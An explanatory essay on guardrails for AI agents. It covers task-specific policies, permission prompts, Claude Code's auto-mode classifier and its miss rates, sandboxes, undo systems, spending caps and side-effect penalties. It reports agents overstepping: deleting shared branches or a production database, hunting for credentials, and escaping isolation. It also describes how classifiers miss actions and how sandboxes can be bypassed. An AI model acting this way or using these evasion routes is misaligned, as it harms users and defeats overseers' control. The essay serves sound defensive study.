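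### Policies that learn from failures

A model that writes a policy once, from the request alone, gets no feedback on whether the policy worked. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model revises its rules before deployment using records of harmless tasks the rules blocked, which show where they are too strict, and attacks that got through, which show what is missing. After each revision, a solver searches for any case in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. Administrators then review the rules and freeze them.

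The resulting policy combines fixed and task-specific rules. The fixed rules apply to every task and include a ban on sending anything out because of instructions in untrusted text. The task-specific rules limit the agent to the tools the task needs. While the agent works, a model only sorts facts about each tool call into set categories, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an email. Code then decides whether the call may run.

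Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks are more open-ended and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. After ten rounds of revision on part of the AgentDyn material, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded on the rest. When not under attack, the agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 60% of tasks with ActGov and 77% without a guardrail.

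In the same test, the agent completed 22% of tasks under Progent, compared with 82% under Progent on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues had a stake in the comparison, and an automated test has no user to approve Progent's requests for wider permissions. Still, the gap suggests that good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to messier work.

ActGov's own rules didn't carry over from one benchmark to another either. With rules revised on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks. With rules revised on AgentDyn, it completed 22% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 76% using rules revised on AgentDojo itself. Rules based on observed failures thus fit the kind of work where those failures occurred. On unfamiliar work they failed safely by blocking nearly everything, which would probably lead users to turn them off.

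### Which costs fall and which rise

Generating rules for each task saves the most work in finding and writing them. In Cardei and colleagues' tests, a model wrote a policy in five to nine seconds for about one to four cents. Developers still have to describe the tools accurately, keep them narrow, and decide what information to trust. Tsai and Bagdasarian needed less than a day to add an email tool and a set of file tools to their prototype.

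Maintenance also takes less work, because a policy that lasts for one task has no time to go out of date. But testing is harder, because the owner of a system like Sapien can only sample the policies it generates instead of examining one fixed text thoroughly. By the 3/n rule for test runs with no failures, someone would have to read 3,000 generated policies without finding a serious hole to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 has one. At three minutes each, that would take 150 hours, and they would have to start again with each new model.

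Running a guardrail takes far longer when its rules are written for each task than when they are fixed. Sapien checks a call in under a millisecond when no yes-or-no question is involved, but it took 148 seconds on average to write a Toolathlon policy. A whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy and 577 with the allowlist. The increase of 131 seconds is smaller than the writing time because the policy also guided the agent, which needed about 20% fewer turns on tasks it could complete either way. An extra two minutes hardly matter for a job that runs unattended, but a person waiting for a reply would notice the delay on AgentDojo's short tasks, where the average rose from between 12 and 62 seconds to between 66 and 144.

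These systems rarely interrupt the user. Sapien returns a refusal to the agent and never prompts the user, while Progent can prompt the user about a small share of updates. Some interruptions would be useful, though. For example, if a request mentions Bob and there is more than one Bob, only the user can say which one they meant.

Generating a policy for each task can reduce both wrongful blocks and residual loss compared with a fixed policy for an open-ended agent, because each policy has to suit only one request. The remaining loss is largest on long tasks. A hijacked agent under Sapien, whose generated policies nobody reads, could still achieve about a third of the attack goals on the full Toolathlon set.

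An owner can reduce that risk by keeping a few fixed rules that override the generated ones, as ActGov does with its general prohibitions. The woman with the full disk could have a model write a new policy for every request but keep a fixed rule against changing her Photos folder. If the model then wrote a policy that allowed the agent to delete anything large, she would still lose the virtual machine, but not the photographs.

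## Approval by people and by classifiers

The woman with the full disk could also put off the decision until the agent tries to delete something. The agent would stop, show her the command, and wait for her to allow or refuse it. She would only need to notice when her photo folder appeared in a prompt, instead of having to think of her photographs beforehand.

Approval by the user handles several cases that a policy written in advance cannot. If a task turns out to need a new permission halfway through, the user can grant it then, and if her request was vague, she knows what she meant. Somebody still has to decide which actions require approval, but a broad rule is enough. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. However, a coding agent may take hundreds of such actions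 in a session, and the user has to read every one.

### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people click yes out of habit.

Users approve 97% of prompts, but a perfectly attentive user might do the same, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for whole tasks. That contrast is more suggestive of inattention, but users can reject a plan because it is a poor design, so the difference doesn't measure attention to danger either.

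Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow whatever runs through an interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule.

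A user who writes such a rule has gone back to a very loose fixed policy. Approval by people therefore tends to protect heavy users least, because they have the most prompts to get rid of.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm because only the text had changed.

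The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. The two checks weren't independent, because testers tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

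The testers probably had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, since nothing they valued was at risk. But people are often more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The decline over long sessions is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

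Even 17% is a low rate for people who have seen few prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some testers may not have recognised the command as dangerous, or may have assumed that a commercial tool wouldn't propose anything harmful. If so, showing people fewer prompts would help less than the theory of approval fatigue suggests.

### Failures that people expect to overlook

Some people do watch their agents closely, but it takes time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) begins with a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these failures into 23 types. They then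 gave 73 experienced users short scenarios, with five types of failure each, and asked how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, and thought it hard to catch. They also considered taking a consequential action without asking both serious and hard to catch.

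Participants rated an agent that asks for permission needlessly as much less serious, at 1.93. This is odd given how many Claude Code users turn the prompts off. Participants may have rated it low because they saw a single scenario, where one needless question takes a few seconds, whereas a working developer may face hundreds.

Since this was a survey of experiences and imagined scenarios, it doesn't show how often people catch a failure in a live session. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. Participants also rated a failure as easier to notice if they had experienced it, possibly because people don't know about the failures they missed.

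Mittal and colleagues suggest directing people's attention to the whole task rather than single actions, for example by letting them preview the work and alerting them when the agent's goals or limits change. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think that people would engage with this. But a plan is written before the agent has seen everything, so it may not mention a folder the agent later decides to delete. The agent may also depart from the plan. Departures from the expected course, including from plans the user had approved, made up 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit posts.

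### How auto mode decides

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of actions:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores broad rules such as the one for Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
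2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code, usually lets a developer see and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer under instructions to block if in doubt. If the model clears the action, it runs. If the model flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model uses the slower reasoning only on the few that look risky.

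The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results because an attacker's text would arrive through them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. But without the results, the classifier can't check facts about the agent's environment. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that name came from a list of the user's own jobs or the agent made it up.

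Auto mode still relies on rules that someone wrote in advance. The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules against such things as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs, and pushing code past review. These rules describe kinds of harm in ordinary language and leave the model to recognise cases, so writing them takes much less foresight than listing forbidden commands. Each user also has little to specify, because Anthropic writes the defaults once for everyone. An organisation may still have to add to them, since by default the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted.

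A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to take over the decisions.

### Danger and consent

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, and its internal incident log contains several examples of overeager actions. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete the matching branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials.

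In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't quite random, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

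In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

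To prevent these errors, the classifier would have to judge how much the user meant by a few words. Better knowledge of what commands do wouldn't help, because it already identified that correctly. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier did better where consent was rarely in question, missing 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

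Users usually know what they have consented to better than any model does. The testers were bad at spotting danger, but the study gave them no reason to think about what they had consented to. Only the user can answer a question such as "Did you mean the branches on the server as well?" To answer "Allow this command?", they have to assess the danger, which the classifier did far better in the study.

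### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

The effect of these error rates depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches about 8 and misses about 2. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. So only about 8 of its 48 blocks, or one in six, stop a dangerous action, even though it is wrong about fewer than 1 in 200 actions overall.

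Anthropic also reported error rates for the first stage alone, which would miss 6.6% of overeager actions and block 8.5% of harmless ones.

| Check on 10,000 actions | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First stage alone | about 9 | about 1 | about 850 |
| Both stages | about 8 | about 2 | about 40 |

Anthropic's second stage adds about one more miss but avoids about 800 wrongful blocks. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if the worst likely outcome is an hour of lost work, but not if the agent can reach a company's only copy of its customer data.

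The proportion of blocks that are justified depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would catch 83 and wrongly block about 40 safe ones, so two in three blocks would be justified. If only one action were dangerous, about 1 block in 50 would be justified. The number of blocks is therefore not enough to judge a classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of recent session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But most of those denials could be mistakes.

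Wrongful blocks are tolerable because most lead only to a retry. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode would be impractical for long jobs if each block ended the session.

Whether two misses are acceptable depends on what would happen without the classifier. A user who turns the prompts off lets all ten dangerous actions through. A very careful reviewer might let through fewer than two, but reading all 10,000 actions would take about 14 hours at five seconds each. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In August, it said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The two statements are compatible because the second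 compares auto mode with typical users, who rarely refuse anything.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode, with much worse results. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old jobs, restarting services, and deleting branches or stored files. They varied how explicit the request was, how many items it covered, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. For each request, a fixed rule used details such as the owner and the ticket number to determine which items the user had authorised.

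An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked through the requests in a simulated environment, where it attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. In this environment, some project files held the records of jobs and services, so the agent could cancel a job by editing a file.

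Much of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised items next to unauthorised ones with very similar names, so nearly every task depended on how far the user's consent extended, the issue behind most of the misses Anthropic had already found. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where an agent oversteps by accident.

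The labels also differ. Ji and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if it touched any item outside the authorised set, whether or not a real user would have minded. Another model, Claude Opus, applied the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Anthropic counted only actions that somebody had objected to, so its figure leaves out unauthorised actions that went unnoticed.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates or applying theirs to everyday use. Their rate is probably more accurate for a team whose members type "cancel those old jobs" on a shared system than for a programmer working alone. It describes auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

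### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

This supports the tester study, but less strongly than it appears to. Users chose their own mode, and Vorwerck describes engineers who go back to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse. The flags could also distort the comparison if the safety systems flag dangerous attempts, because they would then count auto mode sessions in which the classifier blocked the attempt and no harm resulted.

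Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests than non-users. The two groups were not randomly assigned, and enthusiastic users may both adopt new features sooner and be more productive to begin with. The claim that auto mode reduces interruptions is more plausible, since it is designed to remove prompts. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

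Anthropic commissioned a firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 planted attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards, so the result is much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

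The engineers in Vorwerck's account don't rely on auto mode for everything. One at Gusto checks each call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study doesn't show how well people do this when they review only a few actions on a system they are responsible for. The number of actions worth a person's time also depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

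### What the text of a command leaves out

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful command if nothing in its text reveals the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command that follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only the build folder, but in another they delete the source code and its entire history. The prompt is the same in both, so neither a person nor a classifier could tell the two cases apart from the command alone.

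Anthropic instructs its classifier to see through some disguises of this kind. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text appears in the tool calls. It can't judge a script that was already in the project, because it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads. More context seems to help. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave it additional information, such as whether a repository is public, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

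Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace, and gives a model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read, and which outside servers it tried to contact. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

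The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks under Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The six systems included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version that Anthropic sells. The researchers built these tasks to contain the kind of harm that Caper detects. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks by another group. Harm occurred in 6.7% of those tasks under Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% under the other systems.

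Trying a command first works only if the system can undo it. Caper can restore a deleted folder but can't take back an email, so it switches off the network while the command runs. It can then report that the command tried to send something, but an agent whose job is to send email would still need someone to approve the message before it goes out.

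## Limiting damage without foreseeing its cause

The woman with the full disk could copy everything to an external drive before the agent starts, then unplug the drive so the agent can't destroy the copy. If the agent deleted her photographs, she could restore them, whether it had misread her request, run a faulty script or followed malicious instructions on a web page. She has to know which files she needs to keep, but she doesn't have to predict how they might be lost.

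Developers have several ways to limit damage from failures they haven't foreseen.

| Limit | What it bounds, whatever the cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Which files and servers the agent can reach | Harm to files inside, and leaks through permitted servers |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Which accounts the agent can use, and for how long | Anything the credential allows until it expires |
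| Spending or rate limit | Money spent or actions taken per day | The harm that a single action can do |
| Snapshots and undo | How much work a failure can destroy | Effects outside the saved system |
| Delay before a permanent step | Harm that someone notices during the delay | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Small trial deployment | How many people a failure can reach | Harm to anything that all users share |

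### A $200 daily cap

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies with a card that the bank limits to $200 in any 24 hours. A bookkeeper checks the account and cancels the card within two days of any wrong purchase. The agent can waste at most $400, whether it misreads a quantity, repeats an order in a loop or pays a fraudster's invoice. In general, the loss can't exceed the daily cap times the number of days until someone stops the agent.

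The possible loss depends on when the cap resets, how many agents have cards, and how soon the bookkeeper notices the purchases. If the cap resets at midnight instead, a fault that lasts from Monday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon touches three days and can cost $600. Without the midnight reset, ten agents with a card each can waste $4,000. Nobody noticed the break-ins during Anthropic's tests for three months, and a fault that wasted $200 a day unnoticed for 90 days would cost $18,000.

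The cap also prevents the agent from placing a legitimate $250 order without help. And it limits only card spending, so it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger. The company could also limit the agent to 20 emails an hour, which would contain a flood of spam, but one email can carry the whole list. Caps work well when harm grows with the number or size of the agent's actions, but badly when one small action can do most of the damage.

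### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox restricts which files and servers a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that relies on the operating system. By default, commands can change files only in the current project folder. The restriction also covers any program a command starts, so a Python script can't get around it the way it could get around the ban on `rm`. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new ones.

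Anthropic considers both restrictions necessary. Without the network restriction, a hijacked agent could send out the user's keys. Without the file restriction, it could escape the sandbox, for instance by editing a startup script that later runs without limits.

Many agents also need a password or access token for an outside service. The web version of Claude Code keeps the real credential for GitHub, a site that hosts code, outside the sandbox and gives the agent a substitute that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the assigned branch, then adds the real credential. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't steal the real credential.

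A developer can also make a credential expire after an hour, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. However, expiry does little against fast damage, such as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds.

### What a sandbox saves and what it costs

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, which should reduce approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted the prompts, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

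Five months later, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this work takes.

A sandbox poorly suited to an agent's work can also weaken protection. Zhong and colleagues found that sandbox problems contributed to 41 of their 290 reports of file misuse. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests, building projects or using graphics processors. When the sandbox blocks a command, several products offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and users who keep getting this offer may turn the sandbox off.

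The researchers gave agents 11 routine-looking commands that secretly damaged files. Each time, OpenAI's Codex hit a sandbox restriction and asked the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not the damage it would do.

Even a sandbox that fits well doesn't protect the files inside it. This is a particular problem for coding agents, because the project they need to change is often what the user most wants to keep.

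### Snapshots and staged changes

A system can protect files that an agent has to change by keeping the old versions. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Meanwhile, the agent works as though the changes had taken effect. After each command, it receives a list of the files that changed and can undo those changes. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

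With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage from 8 of the 11 destructive commands. In the other three cases, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. In one, a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact, but the user would have had to spot the problem during the review, though a list of deleted files is easier to judge than a command.

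On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. The routine tasks were single file operations, and the 11 destructive tests used projects of at most 41 lines, so the results don't show how well someone would review a full day's changes.

Undo can even help an agent finish more work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's files and conversation to an earlier point but keeps a note of what went wrong. With this system, a GPT-5.4 agent completed 87.8% of 82 long engineering tasks, compared with 62.2% without it. The agent also recovered from 30% of 50 dead ends, compared with 8%. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and the improvement on an existing one was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

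How long a snapshot takes depends on how much the system copies. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) duplicated a 250-megabyte folder, which lengthened a 4.69-second software installation by 1.82 seconds, or 39%. It reversed all 20 failures in a small test. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds per snapshot for two existing systems, which adds up if an agent takes a snapshot at every step. The system in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed, so it added just 1% to 3% to the time administration tasks took.

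Planarian can also reverse some changes on other machines. For example, before the agent changes values in a remote database, Planarian saves the old ones so it can write them back. A developer has to provide such a reversal for each kind of operation, and some operations have no reversal.

### When restoring the past fails

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: the full earlier state must have been recorded, whoever wants to restore it must have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of a web page therefore can't undo the publication of a secret that outsiders have read.

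The researchers classified 536 agent tools and found 203 that can change something. They labelled 115 of these, or 57%, as irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings, also with AI suggestions, he agreed exactly with 75 and rated another 67 as harder to reverse. The count doesn't measure how often agents use each tool, but it suggests that undo leaves a large share of tools uncovered.

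Restoring the version of a document from before an agent's edit also erases any changes a colleague has made since. This happened in all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests with later edits. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph, but someone had to intervene if the agent and the colleague had edited the same line.

Agents are also unreliable at repairing their own mistakes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. For example, an agent might add an item to a shopping cart before an error stops the order. When it rewrites the code and runs it again, it may add the item a second time.

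The researchers estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries left further harm. Two thirds of the harmful ones duplicated something, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all, they labelled 51 recoveries as harmful, and the harm from 49 of them remained at the end of the run. Most of these runs used older models and a shopping application, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Even so, it seems safer for a separate program to restore the earlier state than for the agent to improvise a repair.

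### Delays and small trials

A delay can keep an action reversible for a while. A mail program could hold outgoing messages for an hour, or a cloud provider could keep a deleted database for a week. This works only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends, so a one-hour hold doesn't help a company that takes two days to discover errors. The hold also delays legitimate messages.

Keeping deleted files recoverable is more awkward for the woman with the full disk. If the agent moves files to a trash folder for 30 days, her disk stays full during that time. Snapshots on the same disk wouldn't free the space either. She could move the old virtual machine to an external drive, but at some point she has to free the 40 gigabytes.

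A company can also limit how many people a new agent serves. If it starts with 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, a fault that harms each customer separately can reach at most 1% of them during the trial. The size of the trial doesn't limit the damage if the agent can delete a database that all customers share.

The trial can miss rare faults. A fault that harms 1 customer in 50,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing in the trial, and would then harm about two people after the full release. Whether the company can accept that depends on how severe the harm is.

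### Penalties for side effects

Some AI researchers have tried to state the idea behind these limits as a formula: an agent should do its task and change little else. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one of the best-known versions, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in 2020. They designed it for agents that learn from numerical rewards. Apart from a scaling factor, it replaces the agent's ordinary reward with:

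```
R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
```

Here, R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i from then on. The formula adds up how much the action raises or lowers each Qᵢ compared with doing nothing. The number λ sets how heavily the agent weighs that total.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 5 for freeing disk space, and its other goals include making a photo album. Deleting cached web images doesn't affect the album, so it incurs no penalty. Deleting the photographs lowers the album's Q from 10 to 0, for a penalty of 10λ. The agent leaves the photographs alone if λ is above 0.5. But if another goal is to run an old virtual machine, the agent may also refuse to delete that, even though its owner would be happy to have it deleted.

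The designer doesn't have to know which goals matter to the owner because, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. Turner and colleagues reported that even randomly generated goals made agents more careful in small simulated worlds. The penalty also applies when an action improves the agent's prospects, which discourages the agent from gaining more access than it needs.

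The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline, the situation that the formula compares an action with. If the baseline were the state of the world when the agent started, a colleague's edits would count as changes, and the agent might reverse them. If it were a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent would have a reason to fill the disk again after freeing it, because the disk would have stayed full without the agent.

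AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this baseline includes the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent has already scheduled a deletion for midnight, the penalty gives it no reason to cancel the deletion.

A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism*, allows any scoring function in place of the Q values and adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This could make the idea easier to apply to language models, which don't come with a Q value for each goal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes another method, which learns the penalty from feedback and reduces side effects as far as it can without exceeding an allowed loss of task performance.

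The same paper objects that AUP protects the agent's own options. If the agent deletes a colleague's file that it would never have used, its own prospects may hardly change, so the penalty would be small. A large enough reward can also outweigh any penalty. The bank enforces the $200 cap, so the cap holds no matter how much the agent would gain by exceeding it.

### Outside access and faulty boundaries

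Much useful work, such as answering email or installing software, requires contact with the outside world. *Beyond permission prompts* claims that with sandboxing, even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated". Anthropic's documentation is more cautious, warning that if any data can leave over the network, the agent can leak whatever it can read. This can happen even through an approved site. For example, an agent allowed to publish code on GitHub could publish a password there.

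A sandbox can keep an agent away from data but, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, it doesn't control how the agent uses data it is allowed to read. An owner can reduce the risk by splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the payroll but has no network access, and one that browses the web but can't see the payroll. Neither agent could then email employees their payslips, so somebody would have to find another way to send them.

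The boundary may also be narrower than the user thinks. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools and its connections to outside tools run directly on the user's machine. To restrict those, the user has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

Containment also depends on a correct operating system, isolation software and policy, and on checks that cover every relevant action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the model itself may attack these parts. In the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents got past their isolation through a shared service, and Anthropic's models had internet access that nobody had intended.

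Developers still have to test these limits, but testing a boundary is easier than predicting everything an agent might do inside it. An engineer can attempt a $201 purchase, restore a file from the backup, or try to reach a forbidden server from the sandbox. These tests can miss a route to the server, just as any software test can miss a fault. They also can't help if the agent is allowed to read a secret and write to someone who shouldn't have it. To prevent that leak, someone has to recognise the secret beforehand and write a rule about it.

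## Which rules are worth writing

Anyone who can write a rule still has to decide whether it is worth the effort. The author pays for a rule at the start, but it saves money only when the situation it covers comes up. It is therefore worth writing when:

```
uses × chance of the situation per use × loss averted > cost of the rule
```

### A $2,000 rule against a $10,000 loss

Suppose a company's support agent confuses two customers with the same name once in 100,000 uses and emails one of them the other's records. Each mistake costs the company $10,000 in compensation and legal fees. An engineer could write and test a rule against it for $2,000. The rule would save an average of 10 cents per use, so it would pay for itself after 20,000 uses.

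A small shop that uses the agent 20 times a day would take nearly three years to reach that number. A vendor whose customers run a million tasks a month would reach it in about 14 hours, so vendors have good reason to write default rules that few of their customers would write themselves. A rule that takes very little work can be worth writing even for a single use. If the woman with the full disk values her photographs at $5,000 and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting them, locking the folder takes a minute and saves her $5 on average.

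A rule can also cost money each time the agent runs. If the email rule blocks 1 harmless message in 1,000 and each block costs $20 in staff time to fix, the average saving falls to 8 cents per use, and the company needs 25,000 uses to break even. If each block costs $100 to fix, the rule never pays for itself.

It's hard to tell afterwards whether a rule like this was a good investment. After 20,000 uses, there is an 82% chance that the situation has never come up, so a manager who looks back will usually find that the rule cost $2,000 and prevented nothing.

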